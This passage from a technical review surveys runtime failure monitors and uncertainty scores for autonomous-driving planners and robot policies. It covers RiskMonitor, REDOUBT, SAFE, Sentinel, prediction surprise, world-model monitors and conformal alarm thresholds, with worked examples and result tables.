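Here $m(z)$ is the output of the small network from RiskMonitor-T, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If $m(z)$ is −3 and the highest risk score is 0, the result is 5%. A single road user with a score of 2.5 raises the result to 38%, however many harmless ones are nearby, whereas an average over all road users would dilute that score.

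### The one-metre label and rare positives

The training label is 1 if a recorded road user comes within one metre of the car's planned position at any of the six time steps. Xiong and colleagues call this a collision, but most cases are close passes. The label is 1 in 7.7% of frames for VAD, while VAD's evaluation code, which measures overlaps between vehicles, gives a collision rate of 0.35% at three seconds.

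The label also exaggerates the size of vehicles at an angle, because its boxes are aligned with fixed axes. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, at 45° to those axes, gets a box about 4.5 m square. RiskMonitor's results therefore show how well it predicts close approaches, and it could do well on this label without reliably telling a near miss from a crash.

Xiong and colleagues predict a yes-or-no label instead of the size of the planner's collision loss. That loss adds up overlaps and ignores speed, so a higher value does not mean a worse accident.

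Close approaches make up only 7–8% of frames, so a network could achieve a low training loss by giving almost every plan a low risk. To counter this, the researchers train four copies of the monitor, each on all the positive frames but only a quarter of the negative ones, and average their outputs. In 1,000 frames with 80 positives, each copy would train on 80 positives and 230 negatives, which raises the share of positives from 8% to 26%.

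They also use focal loss, which multiplies the penalty for each frame by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A frame with $p = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its penalty, and one with $p = 0.5$ keeps 25%, so training concentrates on the difficult frames. As a side effect of these two measures, the output is not a calibrated probability.

### Results on four planners

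Xiong and colleagues trained the monitors on the 700 training scenes of nuScenes and tested them on 150 others. They computed the 95% confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes instead of single frames. The results for UniAD were:

| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.0% (58.9–68.7) | 11.6% (7.9–16.1) |
| Overlap rule | 78.6% (72.6–84.2) | 36.6% (23.6–55.6) |
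| Network that reads only the planning token | 81.0% (76.2–85.2) | 31.3% (22.5–41.4) |
| Deep ensemble of five | 81.5% (75.1–86.9) | 42.7% (30.5–56.2) |
| RiskMonitor-T | 82.4% (77.7–86.4) | 36.0% (25.1–46.6) |
| RiskMonitor-G | 90.3% (85.9–94.0) | 61.8% (48.8–72.9) |

The overlap rule needs no training. It applies the one-metre test to the planner's own forecasts, using each road user's most likely path.

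The ensemble's 81.5% comes from applying the overlap rule to each of the five models and counting how many trigger an alarm, not from measuring disagreement between their plans. The variance of the five planned endpoints, which does measure disagreement, had an AUROC of only 59.9%. This poor result as a collision warning is unsurprising, since plans can differ widely on an empty road.

The geometry accounts for most of the improvement from RiskMonitor-T to RiskMonitor-G. Adding geometry raised the AUROC by 6.2 percentage points (2.0–10.9), and then adding a separate risk score for each road user raised it by another 1.7 (0.1–3.3). Without either, the learned monitor was not clearly better than the overlap rule on UniAD.

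RiskMonitor-G had a similar AUROC on the other three planners, but its lead over the rule in precision varied:

| Planner | AUROC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) | Rule's average precision | Precision at 50% recall, monitor / rule | Precision at 70% recall, monitor / rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 90.3% (85.9–94.0) | 61.8% (48.8–72.9) | 36.6% | 63% / 58% | 37% / 19% |
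| VAD | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 51.0% (40.9–59.8) | 37.9% | 47% / 28% | 37% / 11% |
| GenAD | 90.3% (87.3–92.8) | 56.0% (48.3–63.8) | 44.2% | 59% / 66% | 43% / 15% |
| SparseDrive | 90.8% (88.0–93.1) | 54.6% (45.7–63.3) | 47.5% | 54% / 73% | 37% / 15% |

The overlap rule was more precise than the trained network on GenAD and SparseDrive at 50% recall, and on VAD at 30% recall (72% against 63%). None of these three differences is statistically significant, but they show that a simple check can match a trained network on the most obvious cases. However, the rule detects only 45–61% of close approaches and gives all other plans a score of zero, so its precision drops sharply when an operator needs to catch more.

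The rule's success also answers the objection that a network reading the planner's tokens shouldn't be able to have more information than the planner. In about half of the close approaches, the planner's own forecast already conflicts with its plan. The planner learns from hundreds of loss terms, including one for copying the human driver and one for avoiding collisions, while the monitor learns only to recognise plans that come too close.

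### False alarms per minute

A single dangerous situation usually spans several frames, so scores for individual frames don't show how often a driver would hear an alarm. Xiong and colleagues therefore also grouped consecutive alarms into events, and counted an event as false if no close approach began during it or in the next three seconds. They then compared how many close approaches each method detected at the same rate of false alarms. The ranges cover the four planners:

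| False alarms | RiskMonitor-G | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| One every two minutes | 34–54% | 31–44% |
| One a minute | 46–69% | 46–68% |
| One every 30 seconds | 71–84% | 48–75% |

The monitor has an AUROC of 90%, but it misses about half of the close approaches at a rate of one false alarm every two minutes, which would already be intolerable in a car. The 150 test scenes contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure how many close approaches it would catch at one false alarm an hour.

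Xiong and colleagues also tested the monitors in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts UniAD in dangerous situations created from nuScenes scenes. RiskMonitor-G had an AUROC of 87.2% (80.8–92.9) and a precision of 95% at 50% recall. The precision is high because half of the test samples were positive. At nuScenes' base rate of 8%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 62%, almost exactly what the monitor achieved on nuScenes. Braking in response to the alarms also reduced collisions in the simulator.

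### Objects the planner missed

A monitor that reads the planner's tokens might be expected to miss whatever the planner misses. Between 11% and 21% of the close approaches on nuScenes involved an object that the planner had not detected. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the safe frames, RiskMonitor-G caught these shares:

| Planner | Close approaches to detected objects | Close approaches to missed objects |
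|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 79% | 18% |
| VAD | 70% | 75% |
| GenAD | 77% | 64% |
| SparseDrive | 73% | 78% |

Three of the planners pass the monitor their 100 most confident candidate objects. These probably include some that are too uncertain to count as detections, so the monitor can still receive information about objects the planner missed. UniAD passes on only the road users it is tracking, so the monitor has no coordinates for the others.

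The 18% is based on only 40 cases, and the true weakness may be greater. Xiong and colleagues excluded 1,369 of the 6,019 test frames for UniAD because it was tracking no vehicle in them, so the monitor had nothing to compare with the plan. In the simulator, such frames never trigger an alarm, so RiskMonitor gives no warning if UniAD fails to detect the only vehicle nearby.

### REDOUBT's violation energy

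Wang and colleagues had no labels for collisions or departures from the road with which to train REDOUBT's second network, so they derived them from distances. They cover the outline of the car with circles of radius $R$ and measure the distance $d$ from the centre of each circle to the nearest obstacle or road edge. A circle incurs a penalty when $d$ is less than $R$:

$$\varphi_{\text{collision}}(d) = \max(0,\, e^{R-d}-1) \qquad\qquad \varphi_{\text{road}}(d) = \max(0,\, R-d)$$

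The violation energy is the sum of the penalties over all circles, averaged over the $T$ time steps of the plan:

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i}\varphi(d_{t,i})$$

Suppose $R$ is 1 m, the plan has four steps, and only the front circle comes close to anything. The table gives the penalties if it approaches an obstacle and if it approaches the road edge:

| Step | Distance $d$ | Penalty for an obstacle | Penalty for the road edge |
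|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 m | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 m | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 m | 1.23 | 0.8 |
| **Violation energy** | | **0.43** | **0.30** |

The exponential makes the collision penalty rise faster as the overlap deepens. If the energy exceeds a threshold, the training label is 1. The second network learns to predict this label. At runtime, REDOUBT averages this prediction with the planner's confidence in its candidate trajectories.

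Wang and colleagues tested the predictor in closed loop on four planners. When other road users reacted to the car, the average AUROC was:

| Score | Collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's confidence alone | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Second network alone | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Both combined | 75.7% | 79.5% |

The combined score can rank plans by risk, but to detect 95% of violations, it would also falsely flag 58% of the cases without a collision and 53% of those in which the car stayed on the road.

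These figures are lower than RiskMonitor's, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In closed loop, the car keeps replanning, so a collision can result from a later plan than the one the network judged. The training labels describe a single plan's distance from obstacles, which only partly determines the outcome of a drive.

The collision predictor estimates a risk the car can't compute directly, because the car doesn't know where other road users will be. REDOUBT's planners do receive a map, however, so software could measure the planned path's distance from the road edge directly. Wang and colleagues compare the network only with the planner's confidence, so it remains unclear how much the network adds to such a measurement.

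The network also predicts the plan's average displacement error. On recorded drives, its predictions ranked plans by error better than two baselines from the Shifts tests, one of which was RIP's variance. Depending on the planner, they closed 35–73% of the gap in retention area between the better baseline and a perfect ranking. REDOUBT's checks together took 3–11 ms per plan, much less time than running several full planners.

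### SAFE: learning from successful and failed attempts

In robot manipulation, engineers can often run a task many times and record whether each attempt succeeded. *SAFE* (2025) uses these success labels to train a failure detector for vision-language-action models. The detector reads the features in the model's final layer, just before the model turns them into movements, and adds less than 1 ms per plan.

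One version of the detector scores each planning step between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. Four steps with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 give a total of 1.7. Training pushes the total up throughout failed attempts and down throughout successful ones. This makes the data easier to label, because nobody has to mark the moment when an attempt went wrong. But the early part of a failed attempt also counts as failing, even if the robot was still doing well.

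One of the simulators stops when the robot succeeds and otherwise runs until time is up, so a detector that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers cut all attempts at each task in these tests to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC.

The most important test was on tasks that the detector had not trained on. The comparison method stores the features of earlier attempts and checks whether a new one is closer to the failures or the successes. The AUROC was:

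| Robot model and setting | SAFE, training tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Nearest neighbours, training tasks | Nearest neighbours, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 73% | 73% | 66% | 55% |
| π0, simulated | 74% | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 90% | 80% | 92% | 84% |
| π0 reimplementation, simulated | 90% | 85% | 90% | 68% |
| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 87% | 64% | 80% | 60% |

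In simulation, SAFE lost little or nothing with two of the models and 5 to 10 percentage points with the others. On the real robot, its score fell from 86.8% to 64.2%, which removed about three-fifths of its advantage over chance. Part of the gap may come from choosing the detector's settings using the training tasks.

*SAFE* attributes the real-robot result to the variety of failures. In simulation, π0-FAST tended to fail in the same way whatever the task, with unstable movements that took the arm out of the camera's view. A detector that learns this pattern can use it on any task. The 13 real tasks ranged from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, and their failures had much less in common.

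The alarm thresholds were also less reliable on new tasks. In three of the five settings, detectors calibrated on the training tasks raised false alarms more often than intended.

### Errors in unfamiliar scenes

An error predictor's predictions are only guesses in scenes unlike its training data, as in the drop-off area. In the recordings that contain only bends of up to 30°, the planner handles the bends well, so the predictor is trained only on small errors. At a 90° bend, it has to extrapolate and may predict a small error just as the planner enters the bend much too fast.

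The real-robot test is the clearest evidence of this weakness, but it covers only half of the problem. The held-out tasks were new to the detector, but the robot model had received no extra training on any of the 13 tasks, so it was at no particular disadvantage on the held-out ones. In an unfamiliar city, a car's planner and error predictor would both lack relevant experience.

The driving tests provide less evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Wang and colleagues included rare scenario types in their tests but did not report the predictor's AUROC for them separately. Xiong and colleagues used separate scenes for training and testing but did not test a monitor in a city or weather absent from its training data.

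Even so, there were signs of a shift between ordinary nuScenes scenes. When Xiong and colleagues plotted UniAD's planning tokens, some test scenes fell into a gap between the training scenes, and RiskMonitor-T raised false alarms in them. One possible cause is that the monitor learned from the same 700 scenes as the planner. A planner's tokens, like its errors, may look different in scenes it has trained on. Hecker and colleagues avoided this overlap by splitting their data.

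Xiong and colleagues tried to make the monitors more robust by training them on blends of two examples, a technique called mixup. Mixup made no clear difference to RiskMonitor-T and lowered RiskMonitor-G's average precision by 23 percentage points. The researchers suggest that blending the coordinates of two unrelated scenes produces distances that match neither scene.

Geometry seems to generalise to new scenes better than tokens do. In the simulator, where the monitors learned from only about eight scenes at a time, the network that read only the planning token had an AUROC of 64% (41–79), down from 81% on nuScenes. RiskMonitor-G's AUROC fell only from 90% to 87%. A half-metre gap between two vehicles means the same thing in any scene, but the meaning of a pattern in the tokens may depend on the training scenes. The intervals are too wide for a firm conclusion, but the result favours giving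 an error predictor physical quantities where they are available.

Disagreement among the four copies inside RiskMonitor might offer another safeguard. If the copies disagreed more in unfamiliar scenes, as separately trained planners often do, the car could discount a low average risk when disagreement was high. Xiong and colleagues use only the average, so this remains untested. All four copies also take the same planner's output as input, so they have the same weakness as output heads on a shared encoder.

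## Comparing a plan with earlier plans and with what has since happened

An error predictor has to extrapolate in scenes unlike its training data, but a moving car soon gets evidence about how well it is planning. One second after making a plan, it can compare that plan with a newer one and with what happened during that second.

### Temporal plan instability

Plans made one step apart mostly cover the same stretch of time, so a steady planner should place the car in nearly the same positions. Hallgarten, Stoll and Zell (2023), in *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals*, define temporal plan instability (TPI) as

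$$\text{TPI}(\tau) = \lVert p_T^{(\tau)} - p_{T-1}^{(\tau+1)} \rVert$$

Here $p_T^{(\tau)}$ is the last position in the plan made at step $\tau$, and $p_{T-1}^{(\tau+1)}$ is the second-to-last position in the plan made one step later. Both positions are for the same moment.

Suppose the car approaching the fork with the concrete divider replans once a second. The plan made at 0 s puts the car 40 m ahead and 5 m to the left at 4 s. If the next plan puts it 39.6 m ahead and 4.7 m to the left at 4 s, the TPI is 0.5 m. If the next plan takes the right branch instead and puts the car 4.7 m to the right, the TPI is 9.7 m.

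Hallgarten and colleagues measured TPI at junctions in the nuPlan dataset, then let the same planners drive in closed loop:

| Planner | TPI | Driving score | Drives without an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM/MOBIL (hand-written rules) | 0.58 m | 0.75 | 90% |
| Urban Driver (one trajectory) | 1.51 m | 0.58 | 85% |
| GC-PGP (several trajectories, restricted to the route) | 2.80 m | 0.46 | 88% |
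| PGP (several trajectories) | 3.65 m | 0.37 | 89% |

The steadier planners drove better overall, but they did not have fewer collisions. PGP covered only 36% of the human driver's distance, compared with 76% for Urban Driver, and driving slowly may have helped it avoid collisions. Like most of the offline metrics, TPI is used here to rank planners, so the table doesn't show whether a sudden rise in TPI means a particular plan is bad.

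A planner that outputs several trajectories can have a high TPI even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a generative planner gives each branch of the fork a 50% chance and draws one plan at a time. It will switch branches at half of its replans, although both branches are safe and its distribution hasn't changed. TPI is as high for a single harmless switch far from the divider as for repeated switching close to it, which is dangerous because each swerve cancels the last and the car keeps heading towards the divider.

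Unstable forecasts of other road users can also disrupt a planner. *Closing the Loop* (2025) shows a case in which forecasts switched between predicted behaviours and made the car drive jerkily. A second planner, which prepares a fallback for alternative forecasts, was less sensitive to such switches.

Some designers make the planner steadier instead of monitoring it. MomAD, the system in *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025), matches new candidate trajectories to the car's past path, and *MomADv2* (2026) reports a further 6.6% reduction in a similar measure of inconsistency. However, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) found that a fixed pull towards the previous plan delayed the response to hazards, while an adaptive pull avoided this delay. A planner built to stay close to its last plan will also have a low TPI whether or not the plan is good, which makes TPI less useful as an alarm.

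### Sentinel compares distributions of plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, deal with harmless switching by comparing whole distributions. Their monitor, Sentinel, is for robot controllers that generate a short sequence of actions, execute the first few and then generate a new sequence. Its consistency check, STAC, has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences for the current moment, each $h$ actions long.
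2. Execute the first $k$ actions of one sequence, then draw a new batch from the new sensor input.
3. Keep the $h-k$ actions that both batches cover, and compute a statistical distance $\hat D$ between the batches.
4. Add this distance to a running total, $\eta_t = \sum_i \hat D_i$.
5. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.

Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs, using 50 such runs per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. If new successful runs resemble those, no more than about 5% of them should trigger a false alarm.

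One of the distances they use is the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square compares the similarity within each batch with the similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are random sequences from the first batch, $b$ and $b'$ are from the second, and $k$ measures how similar two sequences are. At the fork, let the similarity be 1 for two plans that take the same branch and 0 otherwise:

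| | First batch | Second batch | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches remain equally likely | 50% left | 50% left | 0 |
| The preferred branch changes | 90% left | 20% left | 0.98 |

In the first case, two single plans would differ by 10 m half the time, but the batches match. STAC's running total also detects a robot that is slightly more erratic than usual throughout an attempt, even if it never makes a large jump.

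Agia and colleagues tested STAC on diffusion-based controllers. In PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object, it was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. In another task, two robots closed a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the robots succeeded in 41% of attempts, and the detectors performed as follows:

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
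|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the controller's scene vectors to familiar ones | 100% | 100% |
| Variance of the planned actions at one moment | 28% | 0% |
| STAC | 99% | 7% |

The scene detector flagged every attempt because every box was unfamiliar. In most successful attempts, the robots' plans stayed consistent, so STAC didn't flag them.

### Confident failures and task progress

A robot may put an object in the wrong place without changing its plans. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44%. A car's planner that has missed a pedestrian can also keep producing consistent plans.

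Sentinel therefore has a second check, on task progress. A vision-language model classifies the attempt as on track or failing, based on the camera images so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. With this check added, Sentinel caught 93% of those failures, while the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. Overall, Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel detected 18% more failures than either check alone.

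Another test used 20 attempts by a real robot to push a chair, ten of which failed. STAC caught eight of the failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm.

The model needed to see how the scene changed over time. Given a single image in the box task, it classed every attempt as a failure. GPT-4o, the model used in this test, was also slow, taking 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled, but a car at 15 m/s would travel 210 m in that time.

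Later monitors use smaller networks for this job. *RoboMonitor* (2026) trains a separate network on unlabelled robot recordings, then fine-tunes it on a smaller labelled set to predict failure, completion and the current phase of the task. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses Sentinel's problem definition for a lightweight monitor of vision-language-action models.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also presents methods that do more than raise an alarm. One traces a robot's successes and failures back to the training demonstrations that influenced them most, so that engineers can improve the dataset. Another chooses a sequence of skills by estimating the probability that the whole sequence will succeed.

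### A clock performs as well in the same tests

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attempts in Sentinel's tests usually last longer than successful ones. A clock that uses no sensor data and raises an alarm after a certain number of steps can therefore score well. *SAFE* corrected for the same problem by cutting all attempts at a task to the same length.

Li and colleagues tested such a clock using Sentinel's own procedure and the released test data. In the chair task, it raised an alarm at step 24. One of the successful attempts they show ended at step 16, and one of the failures lasted until step 48. The clock's balanced accuracy on this task was 90%, compared with 75–85% for versions of STAC and 95% for GPT-4o. With only 20 attempts, GPT-4o's 5-point lead could easily be due to chance. In ten versions of PushT, the clock scored 89–100%.

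To remove the clock's advantage, Li and colleagues considered only attempts still running after a quarter of the maximum time, and counted only alarms raised by then. The clock scores exactly 50% in this test because it treats all the remaining attempts alike. STAC scored 49–63% on PushT, so there is little evidence that it gives early warning on this task. Its running total grows with every comparison, but these results don't prove that it merely counts steps.

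The same problem affects FIPER, the monitor that combines a scene score with the entropy of sampled plans. On PushT, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97%, against 71% for FIPER. At the quarter mark, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 53% on PushT and 60% on block stacking. But the clock was never significantly ahead of FIPER on a measure that gives less credit for later alarms.

Li and colleagues confirmed the cause with 816 new attempts by one robot controller. When they stopped each attempt at success instead of running it for a fixed time, and changed nothing else, the clock's balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 97%. Engineers could avoid this in a driving test by making every drive the same length.

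### Prediction surprise

Comparing plans with each other says nothing about whether the world is behaving as the planner expected. For this, the car can check earlier forecasts against the part of the future that has now arrived. Prediction surprise measures how improbable the observed outcome was under the earlier forecast. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\hat y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a convenient score for an observation $y$ is

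$$s = \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

In the unprotected left turn, the oncoming car is 70 m away at 50 km/h. The planner predicts that it will cover 13.9 m in the first second. To arrive after four seconds instead of five, the driver has to accelerate at about 1.8 m/s², which adds 0.9 m in that second. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the score is 9. A correct forecast would produce a score that high only 0.3% of the time, which is a good reason to reconsider the turn.

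*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces this idea to 2006 work by Silva and colleagues, which used errors in predicted states and rewards to detect changes in an agent's environment.

### Updating trust in a model of other people

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use the same kind of evidence to adjust how widely a robot spreads its forecasts. Their model assumes that a person usually takes the steps that lead most directly to a goal. The probability of a step $u$ is

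$$P(u \mid \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(u')}}$$

Here $Q(u)$ is higher for more direct steps, and $\beta$ is the robot's confidence in the model. A high $\beta$ concentrates the forecast on the best step, while a $\beta$ near zero makes all steps about equally likely. After each observed step, the robot updates its belief $b(\beta)$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid \beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

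Suppose a pedestrian can step forward ($Q = 0$), diagonally ($Q = -0.3$) or sideways ($Q = -1$), and the robot starts with equal belief in $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.05$:

| Observed step | Probability if $\beta = 10$ | Probability if $\beta = 0.05$ | New belief in $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 95% | 34% | 74% |
| Diagonal | 4.7% | 34% | 12% |

The robot first gives a 65% probability that the person's next step will be forward. After it observes one diagonal step, this probability falls to 42%, and the robot leaves more room on both sides. This adjustment doesn't require identifying why the person changed direction.

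Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, so the people could not react to it. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the quadcopter that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed farther from people than versions with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 or 10, and it also reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal that the robot didn't know about, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that updated its confidence was several seconds faster.

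*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the idea to driving, using Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts how other road users will move. When confidence in the network falls, the method allows for a wider range of steering and acceleration by the other driver, which enlarges the region the car must avoid.

Fast updates matter because a person can change direction at any moment. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics card and updates its forecasts 125 times a second. The method keeps a joint belief about a person's goal and the model's confidence. The team demonstrated it on a real robot moving among several people, whereas earlier demonstrations had involved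 at most two.

### Forecast errors that affect the plan

A wrong forecast, like ambiguity about another car's path, does not necessarily mean danger. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) therefore compares the plan's forecast and actual costs instead of forecast and actual positions. Its detector raises an alarm only if the actual cost is significantly worse than the costs implied by the forecasts.

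For example, suppose the cost depends on the gap to the nearest vehicle, and the forecasts implied a gap of 6–10 m after one second. A gap of 20 m is at least as surprising as one of 3 m, but only the 3 m gap should trigger an alarm. The paper also gives guarantees on the rates of false alarms and missed detections.

This detector reduces one kind of false alarm, but it depends on a cost that covers everything that matters. If the cost measures only the gap to other vehicles, the detector can't react to a car that is drifting off the road.

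### Comparing predicted and real camera images

World models extend the check from road users' positions to everything the cameras record. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, use one to monitor a robot that commits to 50 actions at a time:

1. The world model takes the latest image and the actions the robot is about to execute, and predicts a vector of features for each of the next few images.
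2. When a real image arrives, the monitor measures how far its features are from the predicted ones and scales this error by what is normal in successful runs.
3. A small network turns the recent errors into a risk score, since a single large error may just be due to contact or a briefly blocked view.
4. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the robot generates new actions to replace the rest of the sequence.

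The world model needs the actions because a moving arm changes the view even when all is well. In simulated household tasks, Liu and colleagues introduced physical disturbances and counted an alarm as timely only if new actions could start while recovery was still possible. This criterion gives no credit for simply waiting until a failed attempt has gone on too long. With false alarms in about 5% of successful runs, the results were:

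| Monitor | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|
| World model with the robot's actions | 78% |
| Second network on the controller's features | 69% |
| Disagreement between sampled plans | 65% |
| World model without actions | 49% |
| World model trained with shuffled actions | 38% |

The controller-based scores in this comparison were computed when the robot committed to its actions, so they could not reflect later events.

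Liu and colleagues also examined ordinary runs without added disturbances. In 48% of failures, the controller's uncertainty was low but the world model's risk estimate was high. Their figures imply that the controller's uncertainty was high in 26% of failures and 22% of successes, so it barely distinguished the two. The world model's risk estimate was high in 65% of failures and 24% of successes. Both scores were low in about a quarter of failures, and only 18% of those were still recoverable in time.

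These tests took place only in simulation, and the network that computes the risk was trained on failed and disturbed runs. Other monitors need fewer labels. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Foresight, which learns from a single success or failure label for each attempt. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a monitor for surgical robots that sets its threshold using only successful runs.

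A prediction error can also mean that the world model is poor. The monitor in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) divides each error by the world model's predicted standard deviation, so errors count less where that deviation is large. This should reduce false alarms in scenes that are hard to predict. But if the predicted deviation is also large in an unfamiliar scene, the division could hide a real problem.

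*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses surprise to reject corrupted sensor input in the CARLA driving simulator. This can protect the car from a faulty camera, but a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is also surprising, so such a filter must not discard images of a real hazard.

### GroundControl tracks the distance to the goal

*GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction surprise to a single number, a robot's distance from its goal. The paper tests this on simulated robots that vision-language models steer according to written instructions.

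GroundControl uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter estimates the robot's distance to its goal and how fast that distance is changing, then predicts the next distance as if the rate stayed constant. The difference between the measured and predicted distance, $\nu_t$, gives the score $\nu_t^2/S_t$, where $S_t$ is the filter's predicted variance for that difference. Suppose the robot is 5 m from its goal and approaching by 0.25 m per step, so the filter predicts 4.75 m. If the robot instead moves away to 5.25 m and $S_t$ is 0.04 m², the score is $0.5^2/0.04 = 6.25$. A score at least this high would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

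The method adds the filter's uncertainty to that of the chosen action, and the highest total in the attempt makes up 30% of the final score. The other 70% comes from lack of progress (25%), steps that fail to reduce the distance (20%), detours (15%) and reversals of direction (10%).

A Kalman filter's own uncertainty is of little use because, with fixed noise settings, its covariance depends only on the number of steps, not on the measurements. The covariance is therefore the same for a robot that heads straight for the goal and one that wanders.

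Darabi and colleagues tested the score on 300 attempts using a variant of the retention curve, which shows the failure rate after dropping the most uncertain attempts. When GPT-4o steered the robot, the area under the curve was 0.002 higher than for a perfect ranking with GroundControl, 0.19 higher with the entropy of the robot's actions and 0.28 higher with a random ranking.

This nearly perfect result is much less impressive as evidence of early warning. An attempt succeeds if the robot gets within 1 m of the target, and the score includes the share of the initial distance covered by the end, so it contains almost the same information as the outcome it is supposed to predict. Darabi and colleagues computed the score after each attempt had finished. They suggest that a version computed during the attempt could trigger recovery, but they did not test recovery.

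GroundControl also needs the distance to the goal, which a robot searching for an object may not have. A car with a planned route has it, but lack of progress is often correct in traffic. For example, a car waiting for a gap to turn left would look stuck.

### Mistakes without surprises and warnings that come too late

A bad plan can unfold exactly as predicted. If a plan passes 30 cm too close to a parked van, the car may follow it perfectly while all other road users move as forecast, so surprise stays low until the car hits the van. A world model might predict the collision, but a monitor that only compares predictions with observations would not react to that prediction.

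When a surprise does occur, the car has to observe it before it can respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and needs two seconds of observations before its score exceeds the alarm threshold. It covers 30 m in that time. With hard braking at 8 m/s², the total distance it needs is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 2 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 44 \text{ m}$$

An immediate alarm would have let it stop in 14 m. For a stationary obstacle in the car's path, the outcome depends on how far away it was when the car made the plan:

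| Distance at 0 s | Distance left at 2 s | After hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 m | hits the obstacle at 54 km/h |
| 40 m | 10 m | hits the obstacle at 29 km/h |
| 50 m | 20 m | stops 6 m before the obstacle |

Any time needed to compute the score or apply the brakes adds to the delay. In Liu and colleagues' tests, about 0.3 seconds passed between an alarm and the first new action. At this speed, the vehicle would travel another 4.5 m in that time.

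Checking shorter forecasts gives an earlier answer but weaker evidence. In the left turn, the oncoming driver's acceleration adds about 0.2 m in the first half-second, which is less than the forecast's standard deviation of 0.3 m. After one second it adds 0.9 m, enough for a clear alarm. A car that starts the turn from a standstill and accelerates at 2 m/s² has moved only 1 m after one second and can still stop. After two seconds the oncoming driver's acceleration has added 3.6 m, which is much stronger evidence, but the turning car has moved 4 m and may already be in the oncoming lane.

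## Setting an alarm threshold with a stated error rate

How early an alarm comes depends partly on its threshold, and most uncertainty scores have no natural unit for setting one. An operator can't decide whether to brake from a denoising acceleration of 1.7 or a scene log-likelihood of −4.7 alone. Engineers therefore compare each new score with scores from runs that went well, and raise an alarm if it is higher than nearly all of them. Split conformal prediction chooses the threshold so that the false alarm rate has a stated limit. "Split" means that the comparison runs are separate from the training data.

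### From sorted scores to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the planner and the formula for the score.
2. Collect $k$ successful runs that played no part in training, and compute one score for each, such as the highest score during the run.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate $\delta$, and take as the threshold the score at position $p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
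5. In use, raise an alarm when a run's score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, $p$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because the score of a new successful run under the same conditions, sorted together with the other 99, is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or on how good the planner is.

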